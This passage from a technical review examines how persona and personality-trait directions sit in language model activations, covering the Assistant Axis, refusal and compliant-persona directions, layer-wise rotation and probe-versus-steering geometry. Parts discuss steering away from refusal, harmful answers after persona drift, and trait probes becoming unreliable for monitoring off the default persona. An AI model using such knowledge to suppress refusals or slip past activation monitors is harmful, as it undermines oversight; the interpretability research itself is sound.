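They also measured the cosine similarity between the axis and each of the 240 trait directions. Transparent, grounded and flexible lie towards the assistant end, and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic lie towards the other. The traits closest to the assistant's mean activation differ somewhat between models. They include calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and strategic and patient in Llama.

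This orderly arrangement is evidence that the persona direction is related to traits. Experiments on base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, also support this. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models, Gemma and Llama, towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma also used fewer words for extraversion and neuroticism, and Llama fewer for openness. The assistant direction therefore seems to draw on human traits that the models learned before assistant training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly found that trait vectors from early pretraining still steer the finished chat model.

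This evidence does not show that the assistant is only a sum of traits. A direct test would subtract the mean role vector from each role vector, fit the result with a weighted sum of the 240 trait directions, and measure the fraction of its squared length that the fit captures. In a residual stream with d dimensions, 240 random directions would capture 240/d on average, or about 5% when d is 5,000. The similar component counts for roles and traits are not enough to settle this, because two sets of vectors can each span four dimensions without sharing any of them.

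A single axis leaves out much of a persona. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon personas in Qwen 3 32B are about equally far from the assistant, yet the model gives more harmful answers after playing a demon than after playing an angel. A sum of several trait directions could capture that difference, since angels and demons differ in kindness.

Personas defined by ethical or political beliefs are harder to explain as sums of personality traits. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports overlapping activations for moral nihilism and utilitarianism, and more distinct regions for conservatism and liberalism. A conservative and a liberal can both be warm and conscientious, so a list of personality traits could miss what separates them.

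### Small cosines among persona, assistant and refusal directions

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, measured cosines among three directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- **Compliant persona:** a difference in means between instructions to answer every question fully and instructions to refuse, evade or lecture. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. Since it contrasts one way of behaving with its opposite, it is a trait direction in the sense used here.
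- **Refusal:** the mean activation at the last token of 450 harmful prompts minus the mean for 450 harmless ones.
- **Assistant:** the default assistant's mean response activation minus the centre of role-played responses across 88 traits, according to the appendix. The main text describes a contrast between prompts that elicit the default persona and prompts that disrupt it.

At layer 20, the cosines are:

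| Pair | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Compliant persona and assistant | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Refusal and assistant | −0.12 | −0.06 |

Zhong and Li describe all three pairs as approximately orthogonal. The compliant persona and refusal directions are the furthest from orthogonal, with a cosine that reaches about −0.23 in Llama at layers 16 and 17. In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, this is about 15 standard deviations from the mean for random directions. Still, only about 5% of either vector's squared length lies along the other.

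The overlap is surprisingly small, given that the contrast for the compliant persona includes an explicit instruction to refuse. The prompts may explain this, because the refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones and so may represent what the user is asking for more than how the model will answer.

The cosines with the assistant direction are harder to distinguish from background overlap. Zhong and Li's baseline is a single random vector, which has a cosine of −0.04 with Llama's assistant direction. Values of 0.10 and 0.13 are not far above 0.07, the mean cosine among arbitrary concepts in the collection by Scherbakov and colleagues. Comparing a direction from the end of the prompt with one from the response may have lowered the cosines.

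A small cosine between one trait and a persona direction is also compatible with the sum-of-traits account. If a persona is an equal sum of n orthogonal trait directions of length one, its cosine with each trait is

1/√n

That is 0.2 for 25 traits and 0.1 for 100. An assistant composed entirely of 100 such traits would thus look nearly orthogonal to every one of them. If the traits overlap, with the same cosine q between every pair, the cosine becomes

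√((1 + (n − 1)q) / n)

For 100 traits with q = 0.3, this is 0.55. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a cosine of 0.10 whether compliance is a small part of the assistant persona or not part of it at all.

Zhong and Li found a much larger cosine, about 0.52 at layer 20, between the assistant direction and the first principal component of 88 trait directions. They suggest that the component is closer to the assistant's identity because it averages over many traits. At a cosine of 0.52, 27% of the assistant direction's squared length lies along the component, compared with about half for the Assistant Axis and the leading role component in the larger models. If the same role-played responses were used to compute both directions, that may explain some of the overlap.

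Zhong and Li's wider claim, which nearly orthogonal directions don't rule out, is that a compliant persona influences whether a model expresses refusal.

### Trait directions extracted under different personas

The most direct evidence for the context account comes from *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. It re-extracts trait vectors under prompts that give the model different personas, and finds that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends materially on the persona. The differences are consistent across traits and personas, and they correspond to differences in how well probes work and how the model behaves under steering. The paper infers that probes and steering vectors made from the default assistant may become less effective as the model moves away from that persona.

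A persona that only added an offset to the activations would not produce this result, because the offset would cancel. The result is therefore evidence against the simple forms of the separate-direction and sum-of-traits accounts, in which v stays fixed. But the change could also come from the text rather than the model's encoding, since an assertive pirate and an assertive nurse use different words and assert different things. In work by Scherbakov and colleagues, changing which language model wrote the stories rotated the concept vectors by about 30 degrees.

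A researcher could separate these explanations by holding the text fixed. They could place the same assertive and unassertive answers after a pirate prompt and then after a nurse prompt, and extract the assertiveness direction each time. If the two directions still differed, the persona would have changed how the model encodes identical words. If they matched, the original difference would have come from the answers.

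Researchers also have to compare the size of the change with the cosine between two extractions under the same persona. Geng and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.595 across character pairs, but this is only a rough guide. They contrasted one character with another, so the characters' other traits affected the directions, whereas re-extraction under a persona keeps the character constant.

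In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. A probe trained on the helpful assistant also predicted and steered the choices of other personas, including an evil persona whose preferences tended to be the reverse of the assistant's. A probe that only detected tasks the assistant likes would usually have predicted the wrong choice for the evil persona, so the probe must at least partly track what the current character prefers.

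Gilg and colleagues studied preferences, not personality traits, and claim only that some of the information transfers between personas. Even for the same trait, some information can transfer when the direction changes. Suppose the directions for assertiveness in the assistant and in a pirate have a cosine of 0.6. The gap between the pirate's assertive and unassertive answers is then 60% as wide along the assistant's direction as along the pirate's own. A probe using the assistant's direction could still sort most of the pirate's answers correctly, although less reliably, and its threshold may need resetting.

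The results best fit a mixture of the accounts. Personas and traits share large axes, so a persona can be at least partly described as a set of traits. The trait directions seem to shift with the persona, but not so far that every persona has a separate code. The evidence for shared axes is stronger, since Lu and colleagues found them in three models. The evidence for shifting directions would be more convincing if the shift remained when the text was held fixed.

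### What a cosine table from the default assistant leaves out

If trait directions depend on the persona, a table of their cosines measured in the default assistant describes only that persona. Under another persona, the assistant's probes could work or fail whether or not the cosines change. Two invented cases illustrate this. In both, the default assistant's warmth direction is (1, 0, 0) and its honesty direction is (0, 1, 0), so their cosine is zero.

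Suppose the warmth direction is (1, 0, 0) and the honesty direction is (0, 1, 0). If a persona rotates both by 60 degrees in their shared plane, warmth becomes (0.5, 0.87, 0) and honesty becomes (−0.87, 0.5, 0). If the persona instead adds (0, 0, 1) to both, they become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

| | Both directions rotate | Both gain a shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the old and new warmth directions | 0.5 | 0.71 |
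| Cosine between warmth and honesty under the persona | 0 | 0.5 |
| Assistant's warmth reading for one unit of the persona's warmth | 0.5 | 1 |
| Assistant's warmth reading for one unit of the persona's honesty | −0.87 | 0 |

After the rotation, the cosines between traits are unchanged, but the assistant's warmth probe responds more strongly to honesty than to warmth. With the shared component, the traits no longer look orthogonal, but the assistant's probes still work perfectly. The cosine between the old and new directions for a trait drops in both cases, so researchers also need the cosines between traits under each persona to distinguish them.

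For five traits and four personas, this means extracting 20 directions and computing 190 cosines. Of these, 40 compare different traits within one persona, 30 compare one trait across personas, and 120 compare different traits in different personas. The rotation in the example would appear in the last group, where the assistant's honesty direction has a cosine of 0.87 with the persona's warmth direction.

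Even a table described as coming from the default assistant may mix personas. If the instruction to be evil also makes the model less like the assistant, the difference in means becomes

(x₁ − x₀)v + (p₁ − p₀)

and the persona's offset no longer cancels. Evil, rudeness and apathy could then overlap partly because all three instructions push the model away from its usual character. Comparing the cosines with and without the part of each direction that lies along the Assistant Axis would show how much of the overlap this explains.

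Cosine similarity can also miss information about personas that a trained readout would find. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) argues that, for models conditioned on a dialogue, researchers should compare personas after projecting the activations onto a linear subspace fitted to the task. This projection can remove the large variations in topic and wording that affect an ordinary cosine. However, fitting the subspace to persona labels biases the comparison towards finding a separation, so the comparison should use held-out dialogues.

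A model can leave its default persona without being told to play a role. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three models. Coding conversations kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, but therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them steadily away from it. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variance in position on the axis. A probe calibrated on the default assistant may therefore be least reliable in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, where the researchers saw some of the most harmful behaviour.

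## How the answer changes from layer to layer

Researchers usually extract a separate vector for each trait at every layer, then report the cosines at one layer. Results at another layer could differ in two ways. A trait's own direction may turn with depth, so that warmth at layer 10 and warmth at layer 20 point different ways. The angle between two traits may also change, though warmth and honesty could turn together and keep the same angle. In measurements so far, most directions turn a long way. Unrelated traits stay unrelated, while the angles between related traits can change a great deal.

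### How layers turn a direction

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a difference in means taken from it is a running sum too. Scherbakov and colleagues write the vector at layer ℓ as

v_ℓ = Δe + Σ (a_b + m_b), summed over every block b before layer ℓ

A block is one layer's attention and MLP. Δe is the difference between the two poles in the token vectors that enter the first block, and a_b and m_b are the differences in what block b's attention and MLP add. The sum of these differences reproduced the extracted vectors to within 1%, and the remainder is rounding error.

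Each block therefore adds a write, w = a_b + m_b, to the vector v that comes in. The part of w that lies along v changes only the length of v, and the part perpendicular to v turns it. If these parts are u and p times as long as v, then

cosine between new and old direction = (1 + u) / √((1 + u)² + p²)

A perpendicular write half as long as v turns v by 27 degrees (cosine 0.89). If the block also cancels half of v (u = −0.5), the same write turns it by 45 degrees (cosine 0.71), so blocks that shrink a direction make it easier to turn.

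The angle between two traits depends on how their writes relate. If a block adds w₁ to one trait vector, v₁, and w₂ to another, v₂, their new dot product is

v₁·v₂ + v₁·w₂ + v₂·w₁ + w₁·w₂

Two orthogonal trait directions start to overlap if a transformer block adds something similar to both, such as a tendency towards longer answers. An existing overlap can disappear if the block's additions cancel it.

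Scherbakov and colleagues measured these writes for 259 of their concepts. In all three models, the MLPs in a run of early-to-middle blocks write against the direction that the concept has at the end of the network, and later MLPs write along it:

| Model | Blocks | MLPs write against the final direction | First MLP to write along it | Best layer for steering | Best layer for reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
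| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 9–18 | 19 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5–14 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 15–22 | 23 | 22 | 24 |

In the middle of the network, attention and the MLPs partly cancel each other. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the sum of all attention outputs up to that point and the corresponding sum for the MLPs have a cosine below −0.7, so the vector at that layer is what remains of two large, opposing contributions. The MLP at block 10 shortens the current vector by about 10%, while the one at block 22 lengthens it by about 4%.

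The two stories in a pair share a situation, and the direction for that situation shrinks and recovers on the same schedule, so this pattern is not specific to traits. At block 19, however, attention writes more strongly along the contrast between the poles (0.18 times the vector's length) than along the shared situation (0.11). The figures in the table come from only eight stories per pole, so each vector contains considerable sampling noise, and the decomposition applies to that noise as well. The schedule is a median over 259 concepts, which makes it more reliable than any single concept's profile.

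The text that a vector responds to also changes with depth. Scherbakov and colleagues projected 3.3 million story tokens onto the concept vectors at each layer of Qwen3-8B. Near block 1, a token's projection correlates at 0.36 with how strongly the word itself is associated with one pole, and this correlation drops to 0.075 by the output. The correlation with preceding words is 0.44 at block 22. The correlation with later words starts near zero and reaches 0.21 at block 32. So an early warmth vector would partly track warm words, a middle one what the text has conveyed so far, and a late one also what comes next. Because these warmth vectors measure somewhat different things, their angles with other trait vectors may differ.

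The same writes predict where steering works best. Suppose a researcher adds a push at layer r. Each later block shrinks or amplifies it by a factor 1 + g, where g is the block's MLP write along the final direction divided by everything that earlier blocks have written along it. Scherbakov and colleagues estimate the effect of the push as

E(r) = Σ m⁺_b × Π (1 + g)

Here m⁺_b is the MLP write at block b with negative values set to zero. The sum runs over the blocks from r onwards, and the product runs over the blocks between r and b. The estimate peaks at layers 19, 15 and 23 in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. When a judge scored steered answers, the best layers were 19, 14 and 22. A researcher could therefore pick a steering layer from the extraction data alone.

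### Whether a trait keeps its direction

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built nine directions for risk-taking in each of four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two came from instructions to take or avoid risks in a task, and two from the model's choices in gambling tasks. The other five came from descriptions of risk-taking or Big Five personality profiles. For most of them, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt.

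They then compared each direction with its own version at other layers. In every model, the absolute cosine is about 0.5 for versions two layers apart and close to chance for versions eight layers apart. Chance is about 0.01 in residual streams of this size. If the cosine halves every two layers, it falls to 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, after eight. This pattern is expected if each block turns the vector in a new direction and later blocks do not turn it back.

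*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports a similar turn for a wider range of models. Henry studied 17 concepts, including formality and credibility, in 29 base models. He divided each model's depth into regions around the layers where a concept separates best, then compared the concept's direction at the start and end of its main region. The mean absolute cosine over 493 concept-model pairs is 0.285, and 15% of the pairs are below 0.1. Noise cannot explain this, because repeated estimates of one direction agree at 0.970. The regions cover nearly half of the network on average, and the largest single-layer turn within them has an average cosine of 0.62.

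Henry describes the direction as settling at the end of a region, which is only loosely true. Across the 598 regions followed by another layer, the directions at the region's last layer and at the next layer have a mean cosine of 0.828, a turn of about 34 degrees in one layer. A direction taken just after a region outperformed one taken at the separation peak in 341 of the 493 cases, but it did so against other layers at a similar depth in only 263, about what chance would give. Depth therefore explains the advantage, and there is no sign that the layer just after a region is special.

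Izawa and colleagues compared persona vectors for evil and five other traits across all layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The direction changes gradually in the early layers, turns sharply at one attention layer (20 in Qwen, 14 in Llama) and then stays stable to the end. Before that layer, the vectors extracted from neighbouring attention and MLP outputs point in opposite directions, and after it they are largely orthogonal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp turn comes within a layer of where Scherbakov and colleagues find that MLPs start to rebuild the direction, although the two groups used very different text.

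The turn also matters for behaviour. When Izawa and colleagues steered the output of one component at a time, they substantially strengthened a trait only at that attention layer, or one layer earlier for hallucination in the Qwen model. Three of the layer's attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, account for most of the effect.

Persona vectors are stable in the later layers, while most of the risk directions keep rotating. The choice of model cannot explain this difference, because Kocielnik and colleagues used the same Qwen and Llama models as Izawa and colleagues. The extraction method is a more plausible explanation. Izawa and colleagues average activations over the whole response, following the persona-vector pipeline. One of the nine risk directions also follows that pipeline, and unlike the other eight, it keeps an absolute cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 between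 versions 14 to 16 layers apart.

One possible reason is that, at the last prompt token, late layers are computing the first word of the answer, so their output there may have little to do with the trait. Averaging over hundreds of response tokens would dilute this effect. But the exceptional direction also comes from different text, so the token position may not be the cause. Researchers could test this by running the same prompts and answers through a model and, at every layer, extracting one direction at the last prompt token and another from the response.

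### Whether the angle between two traits holds

For most pairs of risk directions, the cosine between the two directions at the same layer changes little from layer to layer. Kocielnik and colleagues regressed the absolute cosines of all 36 pairs, at nine layers in each of the four models, on the sources of the two directions (instructions, choices or descriptions), depth and model. The sources explain 60% of the variation, depth adds 4.5% and the choice of model adds 0.6%. Directions built from the model's choices change how it acts, while directions built from descriptions change how it describes itself. These two kinds of direction stay nearly orthogonal at every depth. Absolute values cannot cancel in an average, so the low figures for depth and model are not caused by pairs changing in opposite ways.

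Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for five conversational tones in *ORBIT*, a paper about steering several attributes at once. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, "concise" and "expert" have a cosine of −0.45, while "casual" and "empathetic" have a cosine of 0.46. The same pair of tones can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that choosing a single layer for steering determines the pattern of interference between attributes but does not remove it.

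Differences between models probably do not explain the conflict, given how little the model matters among the four that Kocielnik and colleagues tested, though all four are larger than Llama-3.2-3B. The extraction methods are also alike, since both groups mainly use a difference in means at the last token of the prompt. The choice of pairs explains more. Of the 36 pairs of risk directions, 24 combine different sources, and these are the pairs that hardly change. Pairs from the same source can change a lot:

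| Pairs of risk directions | Number of pairs | Change in absolute cosine over the full depth | Variation explained by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from instructions | 1 | +0.72 | 49% |
| Both from descriptions | 10 | +0.74 | 31% |
| Both from the model's choices | 1 | +0.13 | 6% |
| Instructions and descriptions | 10 | +0.11 | 5% |
| Instructions and choices | 4 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Choices and descriptions | 10 | −0.01 | 1% |

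The cosines among the directions from descriptions are low about a quarter of the way through the network, rise until about halfway and then level off, so they don't follow the straight line that the third column extends over the whole network. The ten pairs of these directions include thrill-seeking and Big Five profiles, which makes them the closest match to the trait directions in other studies. They are much closer to orthogonal at a quarter of the depth than at half.

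The tones studied by Ghasemi and colleagues are related in much the same way. Being concise and sounding expert both affect how long and how technical an answer is, and a layer that starts to represent length would move their directions apart. On this reading, the two papers agree that related directions develop a positive or negative overlap across the layers, while unrelated ones stay unrelated. The evidence is still thin, since it rests on one behavioural domain and one set of tones. It would be stronger if a single study tracked the signed cosines between many trait directions through every layer.

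Other comparisons suggest that the relations are fairly stable from the middle of the network onwards. Scherbakov and colleagues' concept cosines agree closely between models at matching depths throughout the middle third of each network, and the agreement between Qwen and Llama improves towards the later layers. The cosines could still change with depth, because all three models could change in the same way. Within single models, the cosine between the Assistant Axis and the leading role component stays above 0.60 at every layer, and the cosine between Zhong and Li's compliant persona and refusal directions changes little across a few layers of Llama.

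### How pooling and mismatched layers hide a relation

Many papers report only one cosine for each pair of traits. Some average over layers, and others take each vector from whichever layer worked best. Either choice can hide a strong relation.

In a hypothetical four-dimensional example, warmth is (1, 0, 0, 0) and bluntness is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) at an early layer, so their cosine is 0.6. At a late layer, each trait's direction is orthogonal to its own early direction. Warmth is now (0, 0, 1, 0), and bluntness is either (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), which keeps the cosine at 0.6, or (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8), which changes it to −0.6.

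| | Relation keeps its sign | Relation reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine at the early layer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cosine at the late layer | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Mean of the two cosines | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cosine after averaging each trait's vectors | 0.6 | 0 |
| Early warmth compared with late bluntness | 0 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square of the two cosines | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Comparing vectors from different layers fails in both cases. The early-layer and late-layer warmth vectors have a cosine of zero here, so warmth would appear unrelated to itself. Averaging across layers fails only when the relation reverses, whether we average the vectors or the cosines. The root-mean-square cosine shows that the traits are related at both layers, but we need each layer's signed cosine to see the reversal.

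Kocielnik and colleagues found that averaging each direction over layers before comparing it with another changes the cosines by a factor of about eight. They attribute this to averaging vectors from different layers that are nearly orthogonal to one another. The first column of the table shows that rotation between layers is not enough to explain the change, because two directions that rotate together keep their cosine after averaging. Something else must contribute, possibly changes in the cosine's sign from layer to layer. Their baseline averages absolute cosines, so positive and negative values do not cancel.

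Vector length also complicates averaging across layers. Ghasemi and colleagues extracted vectors for several personality traits from Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 7, the longest vector is 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The ratio is only 1.4 at layer 14, and layer 21 has a ratio of 1.6. The trait with the longest vector also changes with depth. Averaging each trait's vectors across layers without first scaling them to length one weights the layers differently for each trait, which can make two traits look less related than they are at any single layer.

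Several results in the literature are open to these objections:

- **Bhandari and colleagues** pool each Big Five direction over many layers, so their root-mean-square cosine of 0.42 describes no particular layer.
- **Ghasemi and colleagues** average the cosines among 13 personality traits over every normalisation step in the model. Most of the averages are small, which they take to mean that the directions are largely distinct. But their own results for tones show that cosines can move between positive and negative with depth, and such pairs would also average out to something small. Honesty and dishonesty average only −0.52, although one is the opposite of the other. Early layers that have not yet formed the contrast may be pulling this figure towards zero.
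- **Nguyen and colleagues** choose a layer separately for each setting. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built vectors that make a model admit in its reasoning that it has seen a hint. In Gemma-3 12B, the vector from a set of reasoning problems called BBH came from an early layer. It worked on other datasets, yet did not align with the vectors built from them. A mismatch of layers could produce this on its own. Within one setting all their methods share a layer, and there a vector from real answers and one from templates have a cosine of 0.80.

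Steering can lead to the same mistake, because the layer is usually chosen separately for each trait. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues chose layer 20 for evil and layer 16 for hallucination. Izawa and colleagues place the sharp turn at layer 20 for evil and layer 19 for hallucination, so the recommended hallucination vector comes from before its turn. A cosine between the two recommended vectors would mostly measure the difference in depth. Probes and steering vectors can also come from different layers. In Qwen3-8B, the best layer for reading is four layers after the best layer for steering.

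### What to state about the layer

A cosine between trait directions is hard to interpret, or to compare with another study's, without the following details:

- **The layer and its relative depth.** Layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but only 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B. By this measure, the two large surveys are comparable, since Geng and colleagues used layer 20 of 28 and Scherbakov and colleagues used layer 25 of 36, both about 70% of the way through.
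- **The exact place in the stream.** Vectors taken after a block, after its attention part alone or after normalisation can differ. So can those from the last prompt token and those averaged over a response.
- **Whether both vectors come from the same layer.** If not, the study also needs the cosine between each trait's own versions at those two layers, which shows how much of the difference comes from depth.
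- **How the researchers chose the layer.** A layer chosen because it steers best, or because it separates traits most cleanly, may give unusual cosines.
- **Any averaging.** A pooled figure should state whether the researchers averaged vectors or cosines, whether they kept the signs, and what weight each layer received.
- **The signed cosines at other layers.** A plot over the whole network is best. If there is room for only a few numbers, values from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through would expose most of the changes that Kocielnik and colleagues found among related directions.

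## What probes show about separate traits

Readings from two trait directions can be correlated even if the directions are orthogonal, which matters to anyone who uses those readings to monitor a model. A trained probe can also point in a quite different direction from the difference-in-means vector for the same trait. For readings to be separate, each must follow its own trait and not change with other traits. Most published studies check the first requirement, but far fewer check the second.

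### Correlated readings from orthogonal directions

Take a body of text whose activations h have mean m and covariance matrix Σ. The readings for traits i and j are vᵢᵀh and vⱼᵀh, and their covariance is the average product of their deviations from the mean:

cov(vᵢᵀh, vⱼᵀh) = E[vᵢᵀ(h − m)(h − m)ᵀvⱼ] = vᵢᵀ E[(h − m)(h − m)ᵀ] vⱼ = vᵢᵀΣvⱼ

The directions are fixed, so they move outside the average, and what remains inside is the definition of Σ.

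Suppose the warmth direction is (1, 0), the agreeableness direction is (0, 1), and the activations' covariance matrix Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Each reading then has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so the readings correlate at 0.8 even though the cosine between the directions is 0. The activations' variance is nine times as large along the diagonal (1, 1) as along (1, −1), so text that raises one reading usually raises the other. If warmth stays at (1, 0), the second direction must be (−0.8, 1), 129 degrees from warmth, for the two readings to be uncorrelated on this text.

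A real residual stream needs only one strong axis to produce the same effect. Let two orthogonal trait directions each have a cosine of 0.3 with an axis along which the activations have variance L, compared with 1 in every other direction. The readings then have a correlation of

0.09(L − 1) / (1 + 0.09(L − 1))

This reaches 0.8 when L is about 45, even though only 9% of each direction's squared length lies along the axis. A table of cosines between traits would not show this effect.

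Accurate probes for two traits can give correlated readings because the traits occur together in the text. In the human baseline of *ActTraitBench* (2026), a test of personality through everyday decisions, extraversion correlates at −0.44 with neuroticism and at 0.39 with conscientiousness, so accurate probes should give correlated readings on text by such people. A correlation is a failure of separation only if it arises because the probe for one trait responds to the other.

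### Why a trained probe points elsewhere

A difference in means ignores how the activations vary within each group, while a trained probe adjusts for it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, study this with the linear discriminant, a probe with an exact formula. It chooses weights w that make the gap between the groups' average readings as large as possible relative to the spread within each group:

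w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without the trait, and Σ_W is the covariance within the groups. The causal inner product also uses an inverse covariance, but that of the unembedding vectors.

Suppose the difference in means is (1, 0) and Σ_W has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8), and its cosine with the difference in means is 0.78. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so it doesn't distinguish them on its own. But it shares much of the first coordinate's noise, and subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate removes that noise without changing the difference between the group means. The standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6. If the readings are normally distributed, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

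If a second trait has a difference in means of (0, 1) and the same Σ_W, its probe is proportional to (−0.8, 1). The two differences in means are orthogonal, but the two probes have a cosine of −0.98. Adding one unit of the second trait lowers the first probe's reading by 0.8 but does not change the projection onto (1, 0). Compared with projection onto its trait's difference in means, each probe detects that trait better in its training data but is more affected by the other trait.

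The result also depends on a setting that papers seldom discuss. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and researchers usually have too few examples to invert Σ_W. Sadeghi and Becker therefore replace it with Σ_W + λI, where I is the identity matrix. A larger λ moves the probe towards the difference in means. In the example, this gives:

| λ | AUROC of each probe for its own trait | Cosine between the two probes |
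|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 0.84 | −0.69 |
| 10 | 0.77 | −0.14 |
| Unlimited (difference in means) | 0.76 | 0 |

A cosine between two differences in means shows whether the average activations shift in similar ways for both traits. A cosine between two probes shows whether the readouts use similar weights, including weights that only cancel noise. To compare the two kinds of vector, a researcher can multiply the probe by the covariance of the activations, because for the discriminant

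Σw ∝ μ₁ − μ₀

This identity is exact only without λ. Logistic regression, which is more commonly used to train probes, can give different weights when there are fewer examples than dimensions, so the conversion is then approximate.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the choice matters in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and for positive sentiment, they computed the difference in means and 13 directions between the two extremes. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on held-out text, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means. They then steered with each direction, adjusting the strength so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the two steered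 about equally well.

In every model, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was. Neither concept is a personality trait, but the algebra is not specific to them.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, also found that methods with similar accuracy can find directions with different geometry. In Llama-3.1-8B, contrastive vectors for three kinds of failure have an average pairwise cosine of 0.82, while the cosines reported for probe weights are 0.23–0.54. The two methods identify the kind of failure about equally often, in 51.5% and 51.2% of cases, compared with about a third by chance.

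### Big Five directions that read better than they steer

The fullest test of trained Big Five probes is *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, by Frising and Balcells. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain every answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a description of the character. They then recorded the model's activations as it answered ten general questions in line with each description. For each trait and layer, they fitted a linear regression to predict the score from the activations and used its weights as the trait direction.

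Frising and Balcells call the five directions approximately orthogonal. These directions are regression weights, so their orthogonality describes the readouts, and the underlying differences in means could still overlap. Suppose two differences in means are a + u and b + u, where a, b and the shared part u are orthogonal and of length one. Their cosine is 0.5. If the activations within each group have a variance of 3 along u and 1 along a and b, the discriminants are a + u/3 and b + u/3, and their cosine is only 0.1 because the probes put less weight on the noisier shared axis.

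They also found that the directions of highest variance tend to align across traits but are almost orthogonal to the regression directions at the last prompt token, which fits this account. Discounting shared axes may be one reason their Big Five directions look separate, while those of Bhandari and colleagues, who subtract group averages, have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.42.

The small number of data points is another reason for caution. Ten items on a five-point scale allow at most 41 different totals for a trait, and Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same total before fitting. In a space of thousands of dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors fit 41 points exactly, so the cosines partly depend on which one the fitting procedure selects. However, the directions were similar across prompts, and each cleanly separated adjectives for the high and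 low ends of its trait, so they are not arbitrary. A test of whether the traits are separate would also project the agreeableness adjectives onto the extraversion direction and check that it does not separate the high ones from the low ones.

Steering was much less successful. Frising and Balcells gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. Directions fitted to the average activation over the prompt moved its choices steadily from one set to the other. Directions fitted at the last prompt token, the kind that had separated the adjectives, did not steer reliably. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect, and it barely changed open-ended answers in any condition.

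*Not Neurotic Enough!*, which Sheta presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, points the same way. It compares methods for raising and lowering each Big Five trait in small Llama chat models. Only activation addition, which adds the difference-in-means vector, both raised and lowered all five traits. Steering with probe weights gave partial control at best, as did directional ablation, which removes the activations' component along a direction. *The Steerable Self*, an abstract that appears to describe the same experiments, reports that activation addition raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer.

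Sheta describes the interventions as sharing one geometric direction. But if the probe and the difference in means pointed exactly the same way, adding either at equal strength would have the same effect. So the vectors differ in direction, or the experiments differed in strength or in how they applied the vectors. Sadeghi and Becker's results make a difference in direction plausible. They could predict where steering would work best by assuming that only the part of the added vector along the difference in means changes behaviour. If so, the part of a probe that cancels noise would disturb the model without changing the trait.

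### Scores that follow one trait at a time

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use projections to measure a model's default personality. For each trait, they compute mean activations under prompts that promote it, suppress it or are neutral. They then measure how far the neutral mean lies along the line from the suppressing mean to the promoting one:

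c = (neutral − suppressing) · (promoting − suppressing) / ‖promoting − suppressing‖²

A judge scores the answers given under the promoting and suppressing prompts, and c determines where the model's own score falls between them. If the two scores are 10 and 90 and c is 0.4, the model's own score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

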